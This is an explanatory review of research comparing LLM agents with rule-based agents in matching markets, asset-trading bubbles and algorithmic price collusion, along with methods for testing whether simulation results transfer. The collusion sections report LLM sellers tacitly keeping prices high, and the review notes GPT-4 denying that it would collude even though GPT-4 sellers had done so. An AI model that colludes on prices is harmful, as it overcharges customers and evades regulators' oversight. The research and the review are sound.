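- *Top trading cycles* has each student point to a favourite school and each school point to its favourite student. Ana points to South, South to Ben, Ben to North and North to Ana. This closes a loop, so Ana and Ben both get their first choice.
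- *Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance* cancels applications that block someone else without helping the applicant. Cleo's application to North pushed Ben out, but Cleo lost the place anyway.

Both results are unstable because Cleo would rather be at North and North would rather have Cleo than Ben. Top trading cycles is strategy-proof, but under the efficiency-adjusted version a participant can occasionally gain by submitting a false ranking.

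Hoshino and colleagues ran these mechanisms in June 2026 with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Five agents submitted rankings for five places, and each knew the others' preferences. For comparison, other groups negotiated their matches in conversation.

Deferred acceptance produced a stable match in at least 86% of runs in every condition. When agents negotiated with randomly assigned partners, at most 60% of runs did. Stability improved when agents could choose whom to talk to, and with some sets of preferences nearly every match was stable. *Random serial dictatorship*, in which students choose in a random order, was the most reliable mechanism for efficiency. At least 99% of its matches were efficient, compared with at most 46% for negotiation with assigned partners.

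The table shows how often participants reported their true preferences.

| Mechanism | Strategy-proof? | LLM agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | about 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted version | No | 87% | about 70% |
| Top trading cycles | Yes | mostly 70–90% (Gemini) | 56–96% |

The comparison with people is strongest for deferred acceptance and its efficiency-adjusted version, where the LLM agents received instructions from the human experiment and had the same preferences. People were more honest under the efficiency-adjusted version, even though it isn't strategy-proof. The LLM agents were more honest under ordinary deferred acceptance, as theory predicts. They also lied often under the Boston mechanism, where lying usually helped them.

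Top trading cycles was an exception to the pattern. Gemini was generally less honest under it than under the efficiency-adjusted version, while GPT-5.2 was generally more honest. A strategy-proof rule makes honesty the best strategy, but an agent still has to understand why. Top trading cycles is hard to follow, and the prompt didn't mention that honesty was best. Hoshino and colleagues couldn't tell whether the agents misunderstood such rules or overthought them while looking for a trick.

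Familiarity may also have helped. Some agents named mechanisms and their best strategies in their reasoning, although the prompt hadn't. An agent that remembers that honesty is best under deferred acceptance might also be honest under the efficiency-adjusted version because the descriptions are similar, regardless of its incentives there. Telling agents that they can't gain by lying under top trading cycles would show whether misunderstanding was the problem.

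False rankings also affected everyone's results. Top trading cycles always gives an efficient match if everyone ranks their options truthfully, but in some job-market conditions fewer than half of its matches were efficient. GPT-5.2 ranked options less truthfully when the scenario was about jobs than when it was about schools or nurseries, even though the rules were identical.

### Do LLM traders create bubbles?

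A share differs from the goods in these auctions because its buyer can resell it. Paying more than a share is worth can make sense if someone else will pay even more later. Prices therefore depend on what traders expect each other to pay, and the rules of exchange do little to keep prices close to what the share is worth.

Two studies ran nearly the same asset market and reached opposite conclusions. Each trader starts with 100 units of cash and four shares. In every round, cash earns 5% interest and each share pays either 0.4 or 1.0, or 0.7 on average. After the last round, the experimenter buys back all shares for 14 each. A share is worth 14 throughout, since 14 units of cash also earn 0.7 per round. Human traders often push the price far above 14 before it crashes.

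*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) found that most LLM traders kept the market close to a price of 14, and concluded that they are unlike people. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) tested 14 language models in April 2026 and reported bubbles like those in human markets. The table converts their figures into the typical distance of the price from 14.

| Traders | 2025 study | 2026 study |
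|---|---|---|
| *People* | *20.7* | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| Model with the largest error | 5.1 (GPT-3.5) | 10.7 (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Model with the smallest error | 0.7 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.03 (DeepSeek V3) |

The studies disagree partly about what to compare the models with. Ouyang and Sui count any price above 14 as a bubble, whereas Henning and colleagues compare LLM markets with 19 human ones. Even the largest error in the 2026 study is only about half as big as the error in the human markets, and six of its 14 models stayed within about 0.6 of the correct price.

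Some of those accurate prices may not reflect actual trades. DeepSeek V3's traders had almost identical wealth throughout, which suggests that they hardly traded. When no bid met an ask, the software reported the midpoint between the best bid and the best ask as the price, so a market could look perfectly rational without any trading.

The choice of benchmark can't explain why GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so much worse in 2026. The prompt should have helped them, since it stated outright that a share was worth exactly 14 at all times. The 2025 prompt gave only the numbers needed to work this out, with a warning about paying more than 14 near the end. Other differences could have pushed prices up:

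- The 2026 prompt asked traders to analyse recent price trends, and its market summary covered only the last three rounds. Both could encourage them to expect a rise to continue.
- The 2025 market restricted orders to a range around the last price, which was 20% either way for people. The order format printed in the 2026 study requires only a price above zero. A limit of 20% can slow a bubble, but it clearly didn't prevent the human ones.
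- The 2025 market lasted 30 rounds and the 2026 market 20.
- The providers may have updated the models between the two studies.

Chance could matter too. When Henning and colleagues mixed six models in one market, prices stayed near 14 in two of three runs and formed a clear bubble in the third.

The prompt is the most likely cause, because Ouyang and Sui showed that it can move prices a long way. The average price in their comparison markets was apparently 16.96. It rose to about 22 when the prompt encouraged traders to follow trends or to buy overpriced shares for resale, and fell to about 15 when it told them to focus on the share's value instead of past prices. (The paper's text describes these numbers as scores for the traders' reasoning, but those scores run only from 0 to 1.)

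Ouyang and Sui also found that bubbles formed in some of the same ways as in human markets. Their traders expected recent price rises to continue, and prices tended to rise after rounds with more bids than asks. Ouyang and Sui acknowledge that the models may have learned these habits from accounts of human bubbles. A fairer comparison would run both prompts on the same versions of the same models, with enough markets for each to show how often bubbles appear.

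## Do findings about price collusion by learning algorithms carry over?

Sellers who compete repeatedly can all earn more if none of them undercuts the others. Agreeing to do this is usually illegal, but sellers may do it without an agreement if each expects the others to respond to a price cut by cutting their own prices. Economists call this tacit collusion. Agents that learn from rewards can learn to collude this way on their own, which has worried competition authorities since around 2018. Most of the earlier comparisons used simulated agents that follow written rules. These agents have no written pricing rules, so comparing them with LLM sellers tests whether findings transfer from a different kind of simulated agent.

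### A market with two sellers

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied two sellers of similar products, and most of the LLM studies reuse their market. Each unit costs 1 to make. If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, the number of customers out of 100 who buy from the first seller is

100 × e^(4(2 − p₁)) ÷ (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1).

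The final 1 represents people who buy nothing. The table shows what the sellers earn per period at some important prices.

| Prices | First seller | Second seller |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 (Nash equilibrium, the "competitive" price) | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both charge 1.92 (the price a monopolist would set) | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| First cuts to 1.66, second stays at 1.92 | 41.0 | 20.2 |

Undercutting earns the first seller a one-time gain of about 7. If the second seller then charges 1.47 forever, the first loses about 11.5 in every later period. Undercutting is therefore unprofitable if γ, the weight on next period's profit, is above roughly 0.4, so fairly patient sellers can keep prices high.

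### What the Q-learning sellers learned

Calvano and colleagues gave each seller 15 possible prices and set the discount factor γ at 0.95. A seller's situation was the pair of prices from the previous period, so there were 225 situations. The seller had to estimate the long-run profit from each price in each situation, which made 3,375 estimates. It updated them with the usual Q-learning rule, using profit as the reward. Suppose a seller's estimate for undercutting is 640. It undercuts and earns 41, but this starts a price war in which its best estimate is 600. The update moves the old estimate toward 41 + 0.95 × 600 = 611, so with a learning rate of 0.15 it falls to about 636. Through such updates, the seller learns to avoid a cut that is profitable at first because of the price war that follows.

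After learning, the sellers captured 70 to 90% of the possible increase in profit from the competitive level to the monopoly level, depending on the settings, and 85% in the main example.

High prices alone could mean that the sellers had failed to learn how to compete. Calvano and colleagues checked this by forcing one seller to cut its price for a single period. When both had been charging 1.78, the other seller cut its own price to about 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods, and more than 95% of the forced cuts lost money overall. Sellers that put little weight on future profits also priced almost competitively, as expected if the threat of punishment keeps prices up.

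The training took about 850,000 periods at typical settings, or eight years if prices changed every five minutes. A firm could train its seller in a simulation first, but when trained sellers faced new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. The new pairs recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time.

### LLM sellers in the same market

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices for both sellers. They collected the main data around the start of 2024 and added newer models in a version dated August 2026. Each prompt contained up to 100 periods of history, notes the model had written to itself, and an instruction to maximise long-run profit. It left out the demand formula and didn't mention collusion. The sellers' prices settled above the competitive level within 300 periods, even though the model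 had no training in this market.

How far the language model sellers priced above the competitive level depended on a few lines of the prompt. One version warned against actions that "undermine profitability". The other encouraged risky experiments and added that lower prices usually sell more, and it led to an average price of 1.69. Prices were clearly higher with the first version, and profits were close to the monopoly level. Sellers with either prompt said in 20 out of 20 tests that undercutting would sell more, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the gap.

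The effect is still present but weaker in some newer models. In February 2026, two GPT-5.2 sellers with the first prompt charged 1.79 on average and captured about 43% of the possible profit gain, roughly half as much as the Q-learning sellers. Garra (2026) repeated the comparison with DeepSeek-V3.1 in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the first prompt and 29% with the second.

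### Fear of price wars

The GPT-4 sellers' notes suggest a familiar motive, avoiding price wars. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were about avoiding one, and most of these came from sellers with the first prompt. To test whether such sentences affect prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation, replaced a seller's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes and asked for a price again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered them by 0.038. Because the two changes went in opposite directions, erasing the notes can't have produced both.

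This is good evidence that the written plans influence prices, but the influence is small. Even with the second prompt, prices were about 0.22 above the competitive level, and only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned price wars. Most of the overcharge must come from something else, or from a motive that the sellers rarely wrote down.

LLM sellers also seem to punish price cuts less than Q-learning sellers do. Fish and colleagues estimated how a seller's price followed its rival's previous price. With the first prompt, a 10-cent cut by the rival was followed by a cut of about 1 cent in the next period. With the second prompt, the response was about a fifth of that. When both sellers charge 1.78, the most profitable undercut is about 17 cents. The Q-learning sellers responded to that undercut by lowering their price 24 cents, whereas the GPT-4 estimate implies a cut of less than 2 cents. The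 estimate comes from ordinary price movements and may understate the reaction to a sudden cut. A fairer comparison would force an LLM seller's price down for one period, as Calvano and colleagues did with a Q-learning seller.

### Sellers with different aims, data and sizes

Real competitors rarely run identical software. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested differences between sellers one at a time, with ten runs per condition. They mostly used a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They counted prices as converged once all sellers had stayed within 5% of the lowest price for 100 rounds in a row.

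| Sellers | Rounds to converge | Average price | Above competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient (γ = 0.95) | 195.1 | 1.80 | 22% |
| Two short-sighted (γ = 0) | 159.0 | 1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 140.8 | 1.62 | 10% |
| One can't see its rival's past prices | 151.2 | 1.58 | 7% |
| One has 32 billion parameters, one 14 billion | 458.4 | 1.78 | 21% |
| Three patient | 208.3 | 2.00 | 46% |
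| Four patient | 542.1 | 1.63 | 23% |
| Five patient | Never in 1,000 | 1.51 (lowest) | 15% |

The two patient sellers must have converged after about 95 rounds, since the convergence test takes 100 rounds. Short-sighted sellers also converged, but to the competitive price, so convergence alone isn't collusion.

For three or more sellers, the last column differs from the paper's figures of 36%, 11% and 3% because Keppo and colleagues measured every market against a competitive price of 1.47. The same demand formula gives 1.37 with three sellers, 1.33 with four and 1.31 with five. By these benchmarks, three sellers reached the full monopoly price of 2.00, and four were as far above the competitive price as two were. Collusion became slower and less complete with four or five sellers, as it does among people and Q-learning sellers, but customers would still have overpaid.

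More patient sellers colluded more, as theory predicts. A result from Fish and colleagues can be consistent with this. They told GPT-4 sellers that earlier profit is "always preferred", which left the average price at 1.69. They didn't specify how strongly to prefer it, and even patient sellers with γ at 0.95 prefer earlier profit and still profit from colluding.

The fragility in the title holds less well for GPT-5-mini, which the team tested in five runs per condition. Two patient sellers charged 2.31, so far above the monopoly price that each would earn only about 24. Pairs of unlike sellers charged less, at 2.00 and 2.09, but still more than the monopoly price. Pairs of short-sighted sellers charged 1.05, barely above cost and below the competitive price of 1.47. The direction of each effect carried over to this model, but its prices were often bad for the sellers.

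### An LLM seller meets a Q-learning seller

Keppo and colleagues also paired the DeepSeek model with a Q-learning seller that had trained against another Q-learning seller. Prices didn't converge within 1,000 rounds in any run. At the end, the lower of the two prices was 2% above the competitive level when the Q-learning seller had stopped learning and 8% above when it was still learning. The DeepSeek seller wrote about keeping its price stable to encourage cooperation, while the Q-learning seller kept jumping between prices.

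The team concludes that mixing algorithms breaks up collusion because the Q-learning seller can't interpret the LLM's signals. That may be right, but Q-learning sellers also lost most of their collusion when paired with unfamiliar Q-learning sellers, and they needed many thousands of periods to rebuild it. A natural control would be to pair a Q-learning seller with an unfamiliar Q-learning seller for 1,000 rounds.

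The Q-learning seller may also have explored too little during training. The reported chance of trying a random price in period t is e^(−0.004t), which decays 200 times faster than the fastest setting Calvano and colleagues used and gives a seller only about 250 random choices in total. If the same setting applied during training, the seller may never have learned a proper punishment strategy.

Diversity also protected customers less than "never" suggests. The overcharge was 8% with a learning partner, about the same as the 7% between two LLM sellers with unequal data, and those two sellers did converge.

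### Four companies' models in one market

In October 2026, Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, mixed LLMs from different companies in a four-seller version of the same market. Lee tested 11 combinations of models, with 20 runs of 200 periods for each. All were cheap models with reasoning turned off or set to its minimum. The table shows the share of the possible profit gain that four copies of each model captured, next to the result for four Q-learning sellers.

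| Four copies of | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% |
| *Q-learning (Calvano and colleagues)* | *56%* |
| DeepSeek Flash | 24% |
| GPT-5 Nano | None |

The Q-learning figure is in the middle of a very wide range, so it would be a poor forecast for any particular model. GPT-5 Nano wasn't competing either, since its prices never settled and drifted above the monopoly level, driving customers away.

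Markets that mixed models weren't significantly less collusive on average than single-model markets. Compared with the single-model markets of the models involved, adding Gemini raised the profit gain, while adding Claude, which lowers its prices when rivals do, reduced it. Two GPT sellers out of four were enough to stop any market from settling.

Gemini opened with the highest price of the four models and then earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, which charged a few cents less. Once a market had settled, Gemini responded to only about one in five new undercuts, whereas a Q-learning seller would normally have started a price war. Lee compares this with older theories of price leadership, in which the firm that keeps the price high loses sales to its followers. High prices can evidently last among these models with little punishment, perhaps because the followers keep their discounts small.

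### The same model behind a different harness

Learning algorithms don't always collude. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested seven standard algorithms, not including Q-learning, in a market where the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. After ten million periods, prices were close to cost in 25 of the 28 possible pairings.

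LLM sellers could avoid this outcome, depending on the harness. In one design, the model received the raw price history, including the rival's prices, and set a price every period. Two such sellers kept prices high. In the other, the model received a summary of its own profits and, every 25 periods, gave a set of probabilities from which code drew the prices. Two of these sellers moved towards the competitive price. The designs differ in several ways, so the contrast doesn't identify which feature matters. It does mean that a result for "LLM sellers" may apply only to one harness.

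When the team paired the first design with a version of the second that updated every period, they saw a pattern they call anchor-and-harvest. One seller sets a high price, the other learns to sell just below it, and the first occasionally cuts its price to win some customers before raising it again. Both sellers can stay above cost even though prices never settle, so a test for a stable price would miss this pattern.

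Bichler and colleagues also wrote a simple program that imitates the second design. It keeps most of its previous probabilities, shifts weight towards prices that recently earned high profits, and tries only a few higher prices. These rules were enough to explain both the competitive outcome and the LLM's profitable undercutting of slower learners. For that design, a rule-based agent like this one may be a better guide to LLM sellers than Q-learning.

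### Measures against high prices

In September 2026, Garra compared three remedies using DeepSeek-V3.1 and the two prompts from Fish and colleagues:

- **Warning:** the prompt says that the market is monitored.
- **Penalty:** code reduces a seller's profit by the chance of detection times its accumulated overcharges. The sellers see the lower profit but not the formula.
- **Entrant:** a third seller joins and charges random prices around 1.47.

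| Remedy | Price, first prompt | Price, second prompt | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 | 1.47 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.47 |
| Penalty | 1.51 | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| Entrant | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.38 |

Each price comes from only seven runs. The penalty nearly removed the overcharge even though Garra found no clear sign in the sellers' plans that they had noticed a regulator. The sellers may have found high prices less profitable, much as a Q-learning seller would. The entrant had the largest effect, but it also took customers, so ordinary competition accounts for some of the drop.

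Instructing agents not to collude is a less predictable remedy. When Keppo and colleagues told patient GPT-5-mini sellers to avoid collusion, the price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, a level at which sellers earn almost nothing. Lee describes a 2026 study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which a ban written into the prompt didn't reduce collusion among GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash sellers, while outside enforcement did. The markets and wordings differ, but a regulator who relied on the first result could find that a similar instruction fails elsewhere. Firms also have little reason to keep an instruction that lowers their profits, and an inspector would struggle to check whether they had kept it.

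### What a regulator could reuse

The Q-learning research gives regulators good reason to watch for high prices even when sellers don't communicate, and LLM sellers can reach such prices much sooner than Q-learning sellers. The research's test for collusion is harder to reuse with LLMs. Many economists count high prices as collusion only if rewards and punishments sustain them. A regulator who looked for a price war after every price cut would find collusion among Calvano's sellers but might find none in a market led by Gemini, where customers also overpay. Blame is also harder to assign in that market, because the seller that raises the price isn't the one that gains most from it.

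Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand a firm's pricing algorithm and test it in a simulated copy of its market. To test an LLM seller this way, authorities would need the exact model version, prompt and harness, and would have to repeat the test whenever any of these changed. Asking the model whether it would collude can't replace the test. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT running GPT-4 in October 2024, it replied that it wouldn't help a merchant collude, although GPT-4 sellers had already done much the same thing in their simulated market.

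The test would also need realistic rivals. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, in which margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. An LLM seller that seems harmless against a fixed price or a Q-learning program could behave very differently when a competitor also uses an LLM.

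## How can a researcher test whether a particular result will transfer?

Comparisons between rule-based and LLM agents often change the agents, the payoffs and the instructions at once, which makes it hard to tell why the results differ. A researcher can test transfer better by starting from a coded environment, replacing only the agents' decision rules with a language model, and then changing other features one at a time.

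Suppose four players play the public goods game with 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4 per contributed token. The game's code fines each player f tokens for every token they keep, so a kept token is worth 1 − f to its owner and a contributed token is worth 0.4. A selfish player should therefore contribute nothing while f is below 0.6 and everything once f is above 0.6. A designer who has seen this jump in contributions in a rule-based simulation wants to know whether it will also occur with LLM agents.

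### Stating the claim and reproducing the original result

Before running anything, the researcher should write down the claim, its level of transfer and the outcome measure. In this example, the claim is that contributions should jump when the fine passes the 0.6 threshold.

The measure a researcher chooses in advance can determine whether a change appears to help cooperation. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) ran a public goods game with punishment on four LLMs. When they added a sentence to every player's profile about being willing to spend credits to make a point, the players punished more. Their average contribution rose by 1.45 tokens, but the share of decisions with any contribution fell by 2.7 percentage points.

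The amount of testing should also depend on how people will use the result. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) recommends the least testing for simulations that only suggest hypotheses, more for those that explain why something happens, and the most for those that guide policy.

Next, the researcher runs the original rules in the code that the LLM agents will use. If coded selfish players don't switch at 0.6, the environment has a fault. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, recall that some findings from older agent-based models turned out to be caused by software bugs. Liu and colleagues found a bug in an LLM simulation when they read the transcripts of a simulated neighbourhood run on DeepSeek V4 Flash. Some households had decided to move,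 but the code hadn't moved them.

Another useful test is to run players who contribute at random. If they reproduce the result, as Gode and Sunder's random traders reproduced an efficient market, the result comes mostly from the environment and the kind of agent may hardly matter.

### Replacing one decision

*Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (July 2026) uses an LLM to replace one small step in Schelling's segregation model, for a single resident. The grid has 400 squares and about 320 residents, who are happy if at least 70% of their neighbours belong to their own group. An ordinary resident compares group labels. The LLM resident instead reads a sentence from each neighbour, either "Sky is beautiful" from the blue group or "Fire is beautiful" from the red group, and its prompt gives it a passion for its own group's colour. It then calls one of two short functions to count that neighbour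 as similar or different. The original code uses the count of similar neighbours to determine whether the resident is happy, and moves it if it isn't. Apart from chance, any difference between the two versions must therefore come from how the LLM classifies neighbours.

In the public goods example, the LLM would choose a contribution and code would do everything else. The prompt should give the LLM the same aim as the original rule. Liu and colleagues found that telling agents to maximise their earnings left contributions near zero, so they switched to a neutral instruction that left room for contributions to fall. That suited their question, but a researcher comparing LLM agents with selfish rules should keep the instruction to maximise earnings, then test separately what happens without it.

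### Checking whether the agents can play

Before the full simulation, the Schelling team tested the classification step alone on four sizes of Qwen3.5. The 0.8-billion-parameter model often called the wrong function, and the 2-billion model got stuck when it had to classify three neighbours at once. The 4- and 9-billion models passed every test. But these tests were easier than the simulation, where a resident can have eight neighbours.

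For the public goods game, the researcher could ask the model what a player earns by keeping 5 tokens when the fine is 0.7 per token kept and the other three players give everything. The answer is 5 + 0.4 × 75 − 0.7 × 5 = 31.5. The model should answer such questions in separate calls, so that its answers don't influence its play. Some questions should require it to work out totals from the history, since the audit of the AI race showed that a model can recite the rules and still lose track of the game. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because models in the collective-risk game answered correctly and then played much the same at every level of risk.

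### What statistical model checking adds

Statistical model checking automates the repeated runs that a simulation needs. The Schelling team used MultiVeStA, a program that requires only three things from a simulation: a way to restart it with a new random seed, a way to advance it by one step, and a number to measure, such as the share of happy residents. MultiVeStA repeats the simulation until the confidence interval around that number is as narrow as the researcher requested, so the researcher doesn't have to guess how many runs will be enough.

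The team wanted 95% confidence intervals no wider than 0.1 at each of 60 steps, and 20 runs of each version were enough. The share of happy residents rose from about 0.65 to about 1 in both versions, and statistical tests at each step showed no difference between them.

This precision was too coarse for the question. One resident among 320 can directly change the share by only 0.3 percentage points, while the intervals could be 10 points wide, so an LLM resident that misclassified every neighbour would probably have passed as well. A more informative test would measure how often the LLM resident's classifications match the rule's, or replace more residents. However, the 20 ordinary runs took 2 seconds, while the 20 with one LLM resident took about two and a half hours. At that rate, replacing all 320 residents would take about 33 days if the calls ran one after another.

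A test that finds no difference doesn't prove that two versions agree. To claim agreement, the researcher should decide how large the difference can be before it matters, and then check that the whole confidence interval for the difference is within that limit.

### Moving the payoffs and scripting the partners

The fine should take several values on both sides of 0.6. The table shows what three imaginary players would contribute.

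| Player | No fine | f = 0.1 | f = 0.5 | f = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises its own earnings | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Gives everything if the prompt mentions a fine | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Gives half out of habit | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A study that compared only no fine with a fine of 0.7 couldn't distinguish a player who calculates from one who reacts to the word "fine". Including the small fine of 0.1 makes it possible to tell them apart.

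When the fine is below 0.6, a selfish player always does better by keeping tokens, but a generous player might still contribute. To test whether agents read the payoffs, the researcher can add an option that neither type of player has a reason to choose, such as a second pot that returns 0.3 per token to each player instead of 0.4. A generous player should prefer the original pot, and a selfish one should prefer whichever pays more, keeping tokens or contributing to the original pot. An agent that regularly puts tokens into the second pot is probably ignoring or misreading the payoffs.

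The researcher can then use scripted partners to separate an agent's response to the fine from its response to other players. In this game, the selfish best response is the same whether the other three always give 20 or always give nothing. If an LLM agent gives more to generous partners, it is reciprocating, and a group of its copies might keep contributing for that reason even if the fine has no effect. In the collective-risk game, tests with similar partners showed which models kept contributing after their contributions had become useless.

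A researcher can check whether an effect appears before its proposed cause could have operated. Liu and colleagues ran another public goods game in which 16 players changed groups every round and saw what their previous group had given. Adding a sentence to the players' profiles about tending to do what the people around them were doing raised contributions by 1.76 tokens. But the increase appeared in the first round, before anyone had seen what others gave, so copying can't have caused all of it. To find out whether copying affected contributions in later rounds, the researcher would have to hide the other players' contributions in some runs.

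### Changing the wording, the model and the rest of the agent

Small changes in formatting can greatly change how an LLM agent plays, so a researcher needs to test several versions of the same prompt. Ye and colleagues distinguish changes that should affect the claimed result from those that shouldn't. In a game with fines, for example, agents that contribute more when the fine is larger are responding to the incentive, but if they contribute more when a paragraph is reformatted as a list, the result depends on how the researcher wrote the prompt.

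A researcher can test whether a claim is too broad by changing a condition that should affect the result. In a simulation by Ye and colleagues, 100 GPT-5.2 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation used a social network. In two versions of the network, about 54% of interactions were between agents on the same side. In a third, where agents with the same opinion started out slightly less connected to each other, the figure was 46%. The result is still valid, but the researcher can't say that echo chambers form among these agents without describing the network.

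*Shachi* (Kuroki, Tian and colleagues, 2025), a software framework from the company Sakana AI, divides an LLM agent into four components: the LLM, a configuration that contains its role and instructions, a memory, and tools such as a calculator. The environment sends each agent an observation and receives an action in return, and all messages between agents go through the environment. A researcher can therefore replace one component, or move the same agent to another environment, without rewriting the rest.

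In the public goods game, the researcher might run the same LLM with and without a calculator, and with a memory of either one round or all ten. If the agents respond to the fine only when they have a calculator, arithmetic was probably the obstacle. If they respond only with the longer memory, they may need to experience the fine before it changes their behavior. Shachi can't make the components completely independent, because a longer memory also means a longer prompt, which could itself change how the agent behaves.

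Kuroki and colleagues also let agents carry their memories between environments and found that this changed their later behaviour. An agent that has just left a competitive auction might play the public goods game differently from a copy with no memories. Agents in laboratory tests usually start with an empty memory, but a deployed agent may already have memories that affect its behaviour.

### Mixing types of agent

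Tests with copies of one LLM don't show what will happen when LLM agents join a population that follows other rules. In such a population, one LLM agent can determine the outcome for the whole group. Suppose three coded players each give the average of what the other three players gave last round, and all three start at 12 tokens. If the fourth player is an LLM agent that always gives nothing, the coded players drop to 8 tokens in the second round and about 0.3 by the tenth. If it always gives 20, they climb towards 20.

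The researcher can start with one LLM agent among coded players, replace the coded players gradually until every player is an LLM, and then mix LLMs from different companies. Raising the share of LLM agents gradually shows whether the effect grows steadily or appears suddenly at a certain share. This test comes last because results from mixed groups are hard to interpret without knowing how each type of agent plays against fixed partners.

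### How many runs?

The players in one run respond to one another, so their decisions aren't independent. For example, a generous first round could raise contributions for the rest of the run. Ten runs with four players and ten rounds each produce 400 decisions, but if any two decisions in the same run have a correlation of 0.5, the 400 contain about as much information on the average contribution as 20 independent decisions. It is safest to calculate one number per run, such as the average contribution or whether the group succeeded, and treat the run as the unit of analysis. Ye and colleagues do this with 30 runs per condition.

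If all ten runs of a simulation succeed, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 69% to 100%. The lower limit is the success rate p at which ten successes in a row would have probability 0.025, so p¹⁰ = 0.025 and p = 0.69. A system that fails 30% of the time would still succeed in all ten runs about once in every 35 sets of ten. The lower limit rises to 88% after 30 successes out of 30 and to 96% after 100 out of 100.

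Comparing two conditions takes more runs. A researcher needs about 58 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to 75%, at the usual 5% significance level. Thirty runs per condition are plenty for detecting a change as large as the 76-point one Ye and colleagues found after reformatting GPT-5.2's instructions, but too few for most effects of a policy.

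Repeating one prompt many times only improves the estimate for that prompt. Suppose the effect of a fine varies between equally good wordings with a standard deviation of 3 tokens. With five wordings, the average effect has a standard error of at least 1.3 tokens, however many times the researcher runs each one. With 26 wordings, the minimum is 0.6 tokens. Dividing 60 runs among a dozen wordings is therefore usually better than running one wording 60 times.

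Liu and colleagues tested 26 wordings of each of five rules in their public goods game with punishment. One rule was that players dislike ending a round with less than the others. Half of its wordings moved the outcome in one direction and half moved it in the other. A researcher who tried only one wording could have confidently reported either result.

The full study had 268 configurations, each a combination of model and wordings. The team then checked how many a smaller study would need to reach the same conclusions. Eight were always enough to identify the strongest rule, which told players to take whatever left them the most credits. But that rule was very easy to detect because it lowered the share of decisions with any contribution by 79 percentage points. Samples of 20 configurations matched the full study's conclusions about all five rules only 52% of the time, and samples of 40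 did so 80% of the time.

### The dispute over validation

A careful transfer test can show that rule-based and LLM agents produce the same result, but not that either behaves like people. Researchers disagree about the broader question of whether LLM agents can stand in for people.

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies in which interacting LLM agents represented people. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective judgements, such as whether crowdworkers, the studies' own authors or another LLM found the behaviour believable. Most of the 35 drew their conclusions from a single run. Even the more rigorous studies often failed to check the behaviour that mattered for their question. For example, a simulation meant to test a social media algorithm needs to reproduce how users react to one another, but researchers tended to check whether the simulated posts read like real ones.

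*Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (2025), the published version of the review, argues that simulations with LLM agents have a problem beyond careless practice, because they are currently neither easy to follow nor shown to match data. Schelling's model is nothing like a real city, but it is useful because anyone can follow how its rule produces segregation. Other models are too complicated to follow, but researchers trust them because they match data.

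Zeng and colleagues argue in *Too Human to Model* that the problem would remain even if LLMs imitated people perfectly. They imagine rebuilding the Bass model of innovation with two characters, Novy, who loves new technology, and Stony, who distrusts it. A conversation takes minutes, so it is unclear whether one chat can represent a yearly step. If the two discuss the weather, the modeller has to steer them back to the product. Stony has to stay in character but also be able to change over the years. If adoption is too fast, the modeller can't adjust the Bass model's parameters, p and q, and has to rewrite the prompts by trial and error.

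This is a thought experiment, so it identifies difficulties without showing how serious they are in practice. The last difficulty seems overstated, because a modeller could still change the price of the product or the number of neighbours each agent meets. Liu and colleagues also showed that adding a single sentence can have a measurable effect. But their results partly support Zeng and colleagues, because a sentence's effect can reverse when someone rephrases it, which makes it a much worse control than q.

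*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* argues that if LLM agents vary less than people, researchers should claim only general patterns, such as "contributions fall over time", and not exact percentages or the paths of individuals. The paper reviews 21 studies, of which 14 compared their results with a human or real-world baseline. All 14 checked the average, but only nine checked the variation. Nine of the 21 studies addressed questions that depend heavily on differences between people, such as how opinions polarise, and only four of those checked both the average and the variation.

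The paper also found that 20 of the 21 studies had done at least some testing of how their settings affected their results. Larooij and Törnberg say that none of the studies they reviewed did the necessary analysis. Both statements could be fair, because the two reviews cover different samples and many of the 20 studies changed only one kind of setting.

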